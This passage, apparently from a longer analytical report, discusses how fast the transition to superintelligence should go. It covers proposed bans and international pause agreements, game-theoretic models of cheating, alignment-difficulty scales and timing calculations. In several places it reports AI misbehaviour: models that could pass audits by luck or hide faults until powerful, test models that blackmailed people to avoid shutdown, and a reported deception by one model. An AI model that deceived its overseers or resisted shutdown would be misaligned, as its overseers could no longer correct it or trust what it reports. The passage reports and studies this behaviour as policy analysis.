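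Staying at this level longer gives developers more time to correct such mistakes. Anthropic describes a process in which developers audit a model with several methods and, if it seems misaligned, try to find the cause. They then undo as much of its later training as necessary and try again. If the same kinds of failure recur, they should change their plans. This is better than allowing a fixed number of attempts, though a misaligned model may still pass the audits by luck.

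The research also has to apply to AI that is much smarter than the systems people studied. Carlsmith expects superintelligence to bring new problems, and accepts that work by top-human-level AI might not be enough, however much of it is done. Building intermediate systems between human-level AI and superintelligence could help, but each one would have to be safe to build and similar enough to the next for developers to learn something useful.

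If alignment research at human level isn't enough, people could use the AI to make better human researchers. The most promising option in the roadmap is whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulated researchers might keep human values while working at the speed of AI. The draft suggests, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of work by powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars. A pause of a few months would be far too short, but Plan A's five years might be just long enough.

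## Spreading the transition over decades

Plan A aims for superintelligence in 2040. Some people want to wait until the middle of the century or later, but they mean different things by this. AI could keep improving slowly the whole time, or governments could stop progress for decades and then let it resume. Governments could also ban superintelligence permanently, but that wouldn't set a pace for the transition.

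Suppose takeoff covers thirty years of ordinary progress and superintelligence arrives after fifty years. With steady progress, AI would advance at 0.6 times the ordinary speed, and a government in office for five years would oversee three years' worth of change. If development instead stopped for 48.5 years and then went at full speed for 18 months, superintelligence would arrive on the same date, but people would have only those 18 months to learn from the AI that comes just before superintelligence. Anyone who proposes a long halt therefore has to say how fast takeoff should go afterwards.

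### Who wants to wait that long

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, begins with laws and institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. International institutions would then keep these controls in place despite rivalry between countries. After that, researchers would develop a science of controllable AI. The plan sets no date for finishing this science, so the whole transition could take much longer than 20 years.

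The blogger starship006 (2024) lists the plan's safety conditions, which rule out AI that improves AI, can break out of its environment, is "unbounded", or is superhuman at general tasks. The blogger objects that these conditions require big sacrifices and that the measures to meet them would be unpopular. The sacrifice has grown since then, because Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, and a ban on AI that improves AI would presumably stop most of that work.

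Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, waiting helps only if researchers find much better methods in the meantime. They hope that people with enhanced intelligence could do this, and they want no one to try to build superintelligence before then. How long that takes depends on the kind of enhancement. If scientists needed ten years to develop a genetic method and the first children needed 25 years to become researchers, those researchers would start work after 35 years. Brain emulation might be faster, but the AI 2040 roadmap's estimate of three to five years assumes help from powerful AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't want anyone to build.

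Their colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement to enforce such a delay. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would rule out training runs as large as some completed by 2025. People could keep using existing AI. Like the Statement on Superintelligence, the agreement sets no end date. The halt would last "potentially decades", until developers can proceed safely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise aims to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions".

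In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes an even longer period, which he calls the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a low level, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best before making irreversible choices. Ordinary life and most research would continue. Superintelligence would have to wait for the reflection to end only if building it were irreversible, which depends on whether people could still correct or switch off the system. Even if they could, a fast takeoff might force other irreversible choices. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that there would by default be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error".

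### A ban with no end date

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), published before the bill was introduced, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

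How much AI progress the bill would allow depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That would have ruled out Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts, since AI at that level would already be illegal. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the version they introduced covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Human-level AI might therefore be legal, but Casar said the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans".

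A later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, so the ban could turn out to be a halt of unknown length. Some supporters seem content with that. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

### What people could do with the time

One argument for spreading the transition over decades is that people could live with each stage of AI before the next arrived. Courts could decide real cases, and schools could see how students who grew up with the technology turned out. In the earlier example, takeoff had to last forty years for governments to build each new system of regulation in time.

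Slow harms would also have time to appear. Manufacturers began using CFCs around 1930, but scientists didn't warn that these gases damage the ozone layer until 1974. If AI caused a harm that took even ten years to notice, a short takeoff would be over before anyone could respond. The table compares takeoffs of different lengths. Its last column applies if alignment needs a scientific breakthrough that has a 5% chance of happening each year.

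| Length of takeoff | When people notice a harm that began at the start and took ten years to appear | Chance of a breakthrough before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 8.5 years after the end | 7% |
| 10 years | At the end | 40% |
| 20 years | Halfway through | 64% |
| 50 years | A fifth of the way through | 92% |

Alignment may well need new science. *A Path to Human Autonomy* discusses the view that alignment involves old philosophical questions about what is good, scientific questions about human consciousness, and the computer science of superintelligence, and that answering them could take decades. It adds that with AI's help, people could conceivably answer them within years. The agreement by Scher and colleagues would give up much of that help, because it halts progress before AI can automate AI research. Slow, continuous progress would let researchers use and study better AI,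 but it would also expose them to systems that are more dangerous.

A long takeoff would also let more people have a say. Someone born at the start of a fifty-year takeoff could vote during its last 32 years, and several generations could each decide whether to take the next step. This goes further than the majority vote Häggström wants. But a vote means little if the economy already depends on AI that nobody can remove. Many of today's older people would also die before the final decision.

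### Deaths, other dangers and tyranny

At today's death rate, more than three billion people would die during a fifty-year wait. Defenders of a long halt can reply that medicine would keep improving, since the halt Scher and colleagues propose is meant to preserve safe applications of AI. This is little comfort to a 70-year-old hoping for radical life extension, but it might be enough for people who give great weight to future generations, as Bostrom does in "Astronomical Waste".

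Other dangers accumulate while the world waits. A background hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to about 5% over fifty years. If dangerous AI already in use added two percentage points to that annual hazard, the total would be 65%. Supporters of a halt can reply that this is a reason to start the halt before such AI exists, and so to set a low limit on training. Governments could also use the time to work on vaccines, arms control and other ways to lower the hazard.

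A restraint strong enough to last for decades could also turn into tyranny. Under the agreement, intelligence agencies would search for chips and officials would interview researchers. MIRI's *Summary* says states could carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed. A government could abuse these powers or use the ban as an excuse to control technology in general.

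Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, but they think the current path creates more, because AI can be used for mass surveillance and police-state oppression. They also point out that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors can watch data centres and leave ordinary computers alone. This is a good reply for the first few years. But if algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, the same training run would need a hundredth of the chips within four years, which is why the agreement also restricts research on algorithms. Even if the restrictions slowed this to 20% a year, a run that now takes 10,000 chips would need about 260 after 20 years and one or two after 50. Inspectors might then have to monitor people's own computers.

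The same restrictions could cause stagnation if officials banned any research that might eventually help build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want narrow restrictions, and a halt to frontier AI would leave most scientific research unrestricted. But keeping the restrictions narrow would be difficult, because the same algorithm might improve both a medical model and a general one.

### How long two countries would keep an agreement

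Cheaper and more plentiful computing can also undermine the agreement between governments. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan calculates when this would lead two countries to abandon a joint pause. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but this time shrinks as both countries add computing power.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating without a timely response, and 1.0 for an open race. Inspectors discover a cheater at an average rate of $m$ times a month, and the other country then resumes development too. If it has $w$ months to respond, cheating doesn't pay as long as

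$$3.2\,e^{-mw}+1.0\,(1-e^{-mw})\le 2.5,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad mw\ge 0.383$$

The monitoring costs each country $27m$ in the same units. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each than an open race, so neither will pay for an $m$ above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that rate of discovery, $w$ must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause. Inspections could still deter cheating after that, but they would cost the countries more than they gain from the agreement.

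| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never agree |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
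| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | They never agree |

Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and by month 31.8 a cheater no longer has enough time to catch up before the pause ends. The figure doesn't mean that the agreement collapses then.

These months depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. An open race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe in his example and an 80% chance in his full takeoff scenario. With the risks from that scenario, a country that discovered cheating would at first rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to race isn't credible. Safety research makes the race less dangerous, and the countries would keep the agreement only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

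Fear of AI can also help the agreement hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that under certain conditions a moratorium is in a country's own interest. In Gan's example, a country that cheats alone faces a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it believed the risk was above 34%, and nothing else changed, it would prefer to keep the agreement even without inspections.

Growth in computing power is the main problem for a halt that lasts decades. In Gan's example, computing power grows almost ninefold in 18.9 months. An agreement that can tolerate seven to nine times as much compute could allow growth of only about 10% a year over 20 years, or 4% over 50. Countries would therefore have to limit chip production as well as training. Stopping much earlier would also help, since a cheater would have further to go. But even if a decisive lead took ten years of full-speed work, the agreement would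 last only about 11 years under Gan's formula for two equally advanced countries. Cheaper verification could make it last longer, as could repeated renewals, which Gan leaves out of the model.

Even a fairly short pause would remove most of the danger in his scenario. A verified pause of three years lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 2.3%, and a fourth year lowers it only to 1.5%. This assumes very productive safety research and that the first country to finish takeoff can end the danger from the other.

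### A takeoff of fifty years

Suppose governments nevertheless agreed on a takeoff of fifty years at a constant speed. The United States would hold twelve or thirteen presidential elections in that time. If each new government had a 5% chance of abandoning the agreed speed, the agreement would have a 60% chance of surviving ten changes of government. If two countries each went through ten changes, the chance would be 36%. To have a 90% chance of surviving all twenty, the risk at each change would have to be about half a percent.

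Some international restraints have lasted for decades. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970, but the US–Soviet treaty limiting missile defences ended after thirty years, when the United States withdrew. A ban has the advantage that officials can leave it in place. Slow progress would require them to approve more capable AI repeatedly, and each time companies and their opponents could lobby to change the pace. Officials would also have to keep adjusting the limits on computing power as algorithms improved.

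Scher and colleagues would give those decisions to a council led by the United States and China, which could change the limits. That makes the agreement flexible, but it also lets two governments decide for everyone else. Within one country, an independent agency like a central bank could protect the pace from elections, but legislators could still change its mandate.

The governments would also need to agree in advance on what would justify going faster. The clearest reason would be strong evidence that the transition had become safe. Another would be a growing danger that only more capable AI could remove. Proof that a rival had broken the agreement might also count, although speeding up in response would restart the race. An economic slump or a company's promise that its new model was safe shouldn't be enough.

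Suppose a breakthrough in the twelfth year reduced the risk of the transition to 0.3%. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, keeping to the schedule for another 38 years would add almost four percentage points of risk to avoid at most 0.3. If no breakthrough had come by the fiftieth year, superintelligence would arrive on schedule even though it was still dangerous. A constant speed for fifty years is therefore hard to justify, even for someone who expects the safety work to take that long. A rule to wait for evidence would avoid both mistakes, but it would require several generations of officials to resist lowering the standard.

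## How beliefs about alignment difficulty shape the preferred pace

People who want to wait decades for superintelligence usually think alignment is harder than people who want to wait months do. But "alignment is hard" can mean that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe if someone launched it today, that further work would make it safer only slowly, or that nobody would notice a failure until it was too late. Someone can hold any of these beliefs without the others, and each affects the best pace differently.

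### Three meanings of "hard"

Published risk estimates often measure different things. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He assumed no further progress on alignment, so his figure is close to the risk of launching today. Greenblatt's estimates of 7% and 75% for an AI takeover assume very different amounts of time and effort, so the gap reflects how much he thinks safety work can achieve. Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is a forecast that presumably allows for the safety work he expects. It would therefore be a mistake to rank the three men by these numbers.

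Progress on current models may also be a poor guide to how quickly alignment work reduces the risk from superintelligence. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a company's models misbehave half as often but each incident does three times the damage, the expected damage still grows by half.

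Whether people notice failures matters just as much. Suppose developers take ten steps towards superintelligence, each with a 10% chance of introducing a dangerous fault. The chance that at least one fault gets through is about 5% if they catch 95% of faults in time, and about 40% if they catch only half. Going more slowly helps if faults show up with use, but not if a model hides them until it is powerful.

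### Scales of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. The company suggested that if the truth is close to the pessimistic scenario, people might halt AI progress while they work on safety.

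Anthropic also warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. It wrote that it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but had to prepare for the faster one it expected.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a forum post (Martin, 2023), offers a finer scale based on which methods would be enough to align AI. The table's last column adds what each group of levels implies for pace.

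| Level | What is enough to align powerful AI | What more time could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ordinary training, human feedback, or AI feedback as well | Little for alignment, more for misuse and social disruption |
| 4–6 | AI that helps people oversee other AI, does research on oversight and looks inside models | Let researchers finish these methods and apply them |
| 7 | Dangerous experiments on contained AI that defeats those methods | Allow more experiments before release |
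| 8–9 | Theory worked out in advance, or a replacement for deep learning | Help only if it comes before the dangerous AI exists |
| 10 | Nothing | Postpone the danger |

Above level 3, good behaviour is no longer enough evidence of safety, because a model that earns perfect ratings from people has probably learned to show them what they want to see. Martin assumes that above level 7, AI capabilities increase so much and so suddenly that earlier methods fail and experiments are no longer safe. In 2023 he placed the methods then in use between levels 2 and 3. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, adds that alignment gets harder to verify further up the scale.

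The scale ranks methods but doesn't estimate how long they take to develop. Two people could agree on level 6, but one might expect the work to take two years and the other twenty. They might also disagree about how capable the aligned AI has to be. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks people only need to align an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, much like Carlsmith's alignment MVP.

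*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out that an alignment method too weak for the real level of difficulty may make AI more useful and easier to sell while hiding the problem. Suppose the risk seems to fall from 50% to 4.8% over 12 years of alignment work, but half of the original risk came from hidden faults that the work did not fix. The real risk would still be about 27%.

### Why harder does not always mean slower

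Under the simple timing rule, the transition should go ahead once its risk has fallen to $m/(m+r)$, where $m$ is the background hazard and $r$ is the rate of safety progress. The table applies this rule to a starting risk of 50% and a background hazard of 1% a year.

| Safety progress rate | Best wait | Risk when the transition goes ahead | Chance of surviving both the wait and the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
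| 0.01 | None | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 22 years | 17% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 12 years | 4.8% | 85% |
| 1 | 4 years | 1% | 95% |

If safety work is very productive, the transition becomes fairly safe within a few years. If the work is somewhat slower, a longer wait is justified because it reduces the transition's risk by more than the background hazard adds. But if safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year, the background hazard offsets that reduction. The optimal wait is longest, about 23 years, when safety work removes roughly 3% of the risk a year. Below that rate, the optimal wait gets shorter as alignment gets harder.

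A higher starting risk, by contrast, never shortens the wait. Once some waiting is worthwhile, each doubling of the starting risk lengthens the best wait by the time safety work takes to halve the risk, which is 3.5 years at a rate of 0.2 and 14 years at 0.05. At a rate of 0.2, Dalrymple's change of mind would shorten the best wait from 11–12 years to between three months and two and a half years.

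Bostrom's results for people now alive show the same pattern, but discounting changes the answer when progress is slow. With a 50% starting risk and 1% progress a year, launching immediately is best if future years are not discounted. If they are discounted at 3%, the best wait is 29 years at that rate of progress and 142 years at 0.1% a year, and with no progress it is best never to launch.

Someone who expects no safety progress gains nothing by waiting, since the gamble would be just as dangerous in fifty years. He has reason to favour a ban only if he rejects the gamble altogether. By Bostrom's formulas, he should reject it if the risk is above 97% when all years count equally, or above 44% with a 3% discount rate. The 44% threshold rises to 72% if life after the launch would be twice as good. Under the simple timing rule, a permanent ban is never best.

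Yudkowsky and Soares are also pessimists, but they hope researchers with enhanced intelligence could eventually find better methods. Suppose the risk from launching stays at 99% for 35 years and those researchers then reduce it to 20%. With a background hazard of 1% a year, waiting gives a 56% chance of survival, compared with 1% for launching now. On these assumptions, a long halt makes sense even though safety work achieves almost nothing for decades.

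### Who believes what

Some researchers have become much more optimistic about alignment. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that models learn human values from human writing, and that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes because progress has been smooth.

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) gives more detailed evidence. Anthropic has one AI system try to provoke another into misbehaving, and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much more aligned between May and November 2025. In one kind of test, models have a chance to act against people, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. After some simple changes to training, the rate at which they did so fell to almost zero.

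But Leike thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models do. His team made little progress in 2025 on overseeing tasks whose results are hard to judge, and he worries that self-improving AI could leave little time to solve this problem. The attack on Hugging Face and the deception by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, both later in 2026, weaken the case that the industry's alignment problems are steadily disappearing, though they don't contradict his measurements of Anthropic's models.

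| Who | Risk from AI | What safety work can do | Whether people would notice failures in time | Preferred pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Gives no figure | A great deal, with AI doing much of it | Yes, while they understand what models do | Doesn't name one |
| Amodei | 25% chance of a very bad outcome | Make the risk very small | Expects so, and would stop if he lost confidence in safety | Short waits, and limits tied to safety |
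| Greenblatt | 75% if hardly anyone tries | Reduce it to 7% with ten years and wide cooperation | Harder once AI is far beyond people | Ten years, if governments cooperate |
| Bostrom | Tries values from 1% to 99% | Most just after the system exists | Tests catch only very dangerous systems reliably | Build quickly, then pause briefly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certain with current methods | Little without much better methods | Probably too late | A halt of unlimited length |

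Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards inadequate and sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to find out in time if the company can't build superintelligence safely. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how people build AI, and he rejects the comparison to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". His argument is a good reason to expect safety work to help, but it doesn't show that six weeks or 90 days would be enough. His promise to stop if he came to doubt that AI can be safe is useful only if the warning signs appear before a catastrophe.

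The dispute between Leike and Yudkowsky is mostly factual. Leike expects capability to grow in small steps that let researchers improve their safeguards as they go, while Yudkowsky fears there won't be time for this. Greenblatt shares some of Leike's optimism and says methods for overseeing stronger AI have worked better than he expected. But he also told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, which is a strong reason to slow down if they would use the time well.

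Bostrom differs from Yudkowsky and Soares partly over facts and partly over values. In his model, if the starting risk is 99% and safety work achieves nothing, the best choice is never to launch, even when all years of life count equally. At 95%, under the same assumptions, the best choice is to launch immediately. Few people who care about future generations would accept launching at that risk, so in this range the disagreement is mainly about moral weights. Facts matter more again when the risk is moderate and safety work is fast, because almost everyone would then be satisfied with a wait of a year or two.

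Trust in governments affects how dangerous people expect the wait to be. Amodei worries that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first. Bostrom warns that a pause could lead to an international race to get ahead, or to a control system that makes the world more totalitarian. If someone thinks government control would add two percentage points a year to the background hazard, the best wait falls from 12 years to less than seven, assuming a 50% starting risk and a safety progress rate of 0.2.

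The US and Chinese governments gave people some reason to distrust them after Amodei's first essay. The newsletter writer Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Others distrust companies more. The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't make their systems safe enough without regulation.

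### What speakers on one podcast disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked systematically for the sources of such disagreements in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast released from 2018 to 2026. Two AI models broke each speaker's argument about AI into a conclusion and its premises, and a third combined their results. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value, and filled in premises that speakers had left unstated.

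The models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, giving 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of these, the conclusions contradicted each other. For each pair, the models looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. On average, 40% of these disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

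The study's main example compares the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Four of their other disagreements depend on this one. They also disagree about whether many good AI systems could contain a failure and whether the countermeasures people found for past technologies are relevant to a disaster that leaves no second chance.

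If somebody can control the pace of takeoff, part of the first disagreement disappears. Governments could then choose gradual progress, so even someone who shares Yampolskiy's forecast for an uncontrolled takeoff might expect safety measures to keep up with a slower one. People would still disagree about whether a failure would be recoverable. A slower pace also wouldn't address Yampolskiy's claim that permanent control is impossible.

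The study draws on one podcast's guests, who don't represent everyone in the debate and whose stated arguments may differ from their private reasons. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check covered only the extraction, not the later analysis of disagreements. The study is also about why people disagree about AI risk, not how fast to go. Two people could agree completely about the risk and still prefer waits of eight months and 11 years because only one of them gives weight to future generations. So values probably matter more for the choice of pace than the study's 11% suggests.

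### Deciding without knowing how hard it is

Martin warns that a strategy that works well if alignment is easy could cause an existential catastrophe if alignment is hard. Suppose a decision-maker thinks the starting risk is equally likely to be 5% or 80%. The safety progress rate is 0.2 either way, and the background hazard is 1% a year. The table shows the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition.

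| Policy | If the starting risk is 5% | If it is 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead at once | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Wait 11 years | 89% | 82% | 85% |
| Wait 14 years | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| Learn the starting risk after three years, then decide | 94% | 83% | 89% |

Preparing for the hard case loses eight percentage points if alignment turns out to be easy, while preparing for the easy case loses more than 60 if it turns out to be hard. This supports Anthropic's 2023 advice to assume that the pessimistic scenario may be true until there is enough evidence against it. Waiting to learn how hard alignment is also does little harm here, because safety work continues in the meantime.

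The advice depends on safety work being effective in the hard case. If the 80% risk never fell, a 14-year wait would lower the chance of surviving from 20% to 17% in the hard case, and the average from 57.5% to 52%. An unsure decision-maker should therefore try to learn both how high the risk is now and how quickly safety work reduces it.

Information is worth waiting for only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a government would otherwise launch immediately, but a one-year test could reveal that the starting risk is 80% (the hard case) instead of 5% (the easy case), in which case it would wait as long as the timing rule suggests. A perfect test is worth the year if the chance of the hard case is above about 1.5%, even if safety work does nothing in the easy case. If the test detects the hard case only one time in ten, the chance of the hard case must be above about 5%, and most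 of the benefit comes from the year's safety work instead of the test. So people who believe that dangerous AI would look safe until late have less reason to wait for ordinary tests and more reason to spend the time on better ones.

In Bostrom's model, testing is most valuable while the danger is high. If the system exists now, the best use of test results raises the expected value of the outcome by 3–4%. If it arrives in 20 years and safety work has removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year until then, the gain is only 0.06%. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers can and will act on the results.
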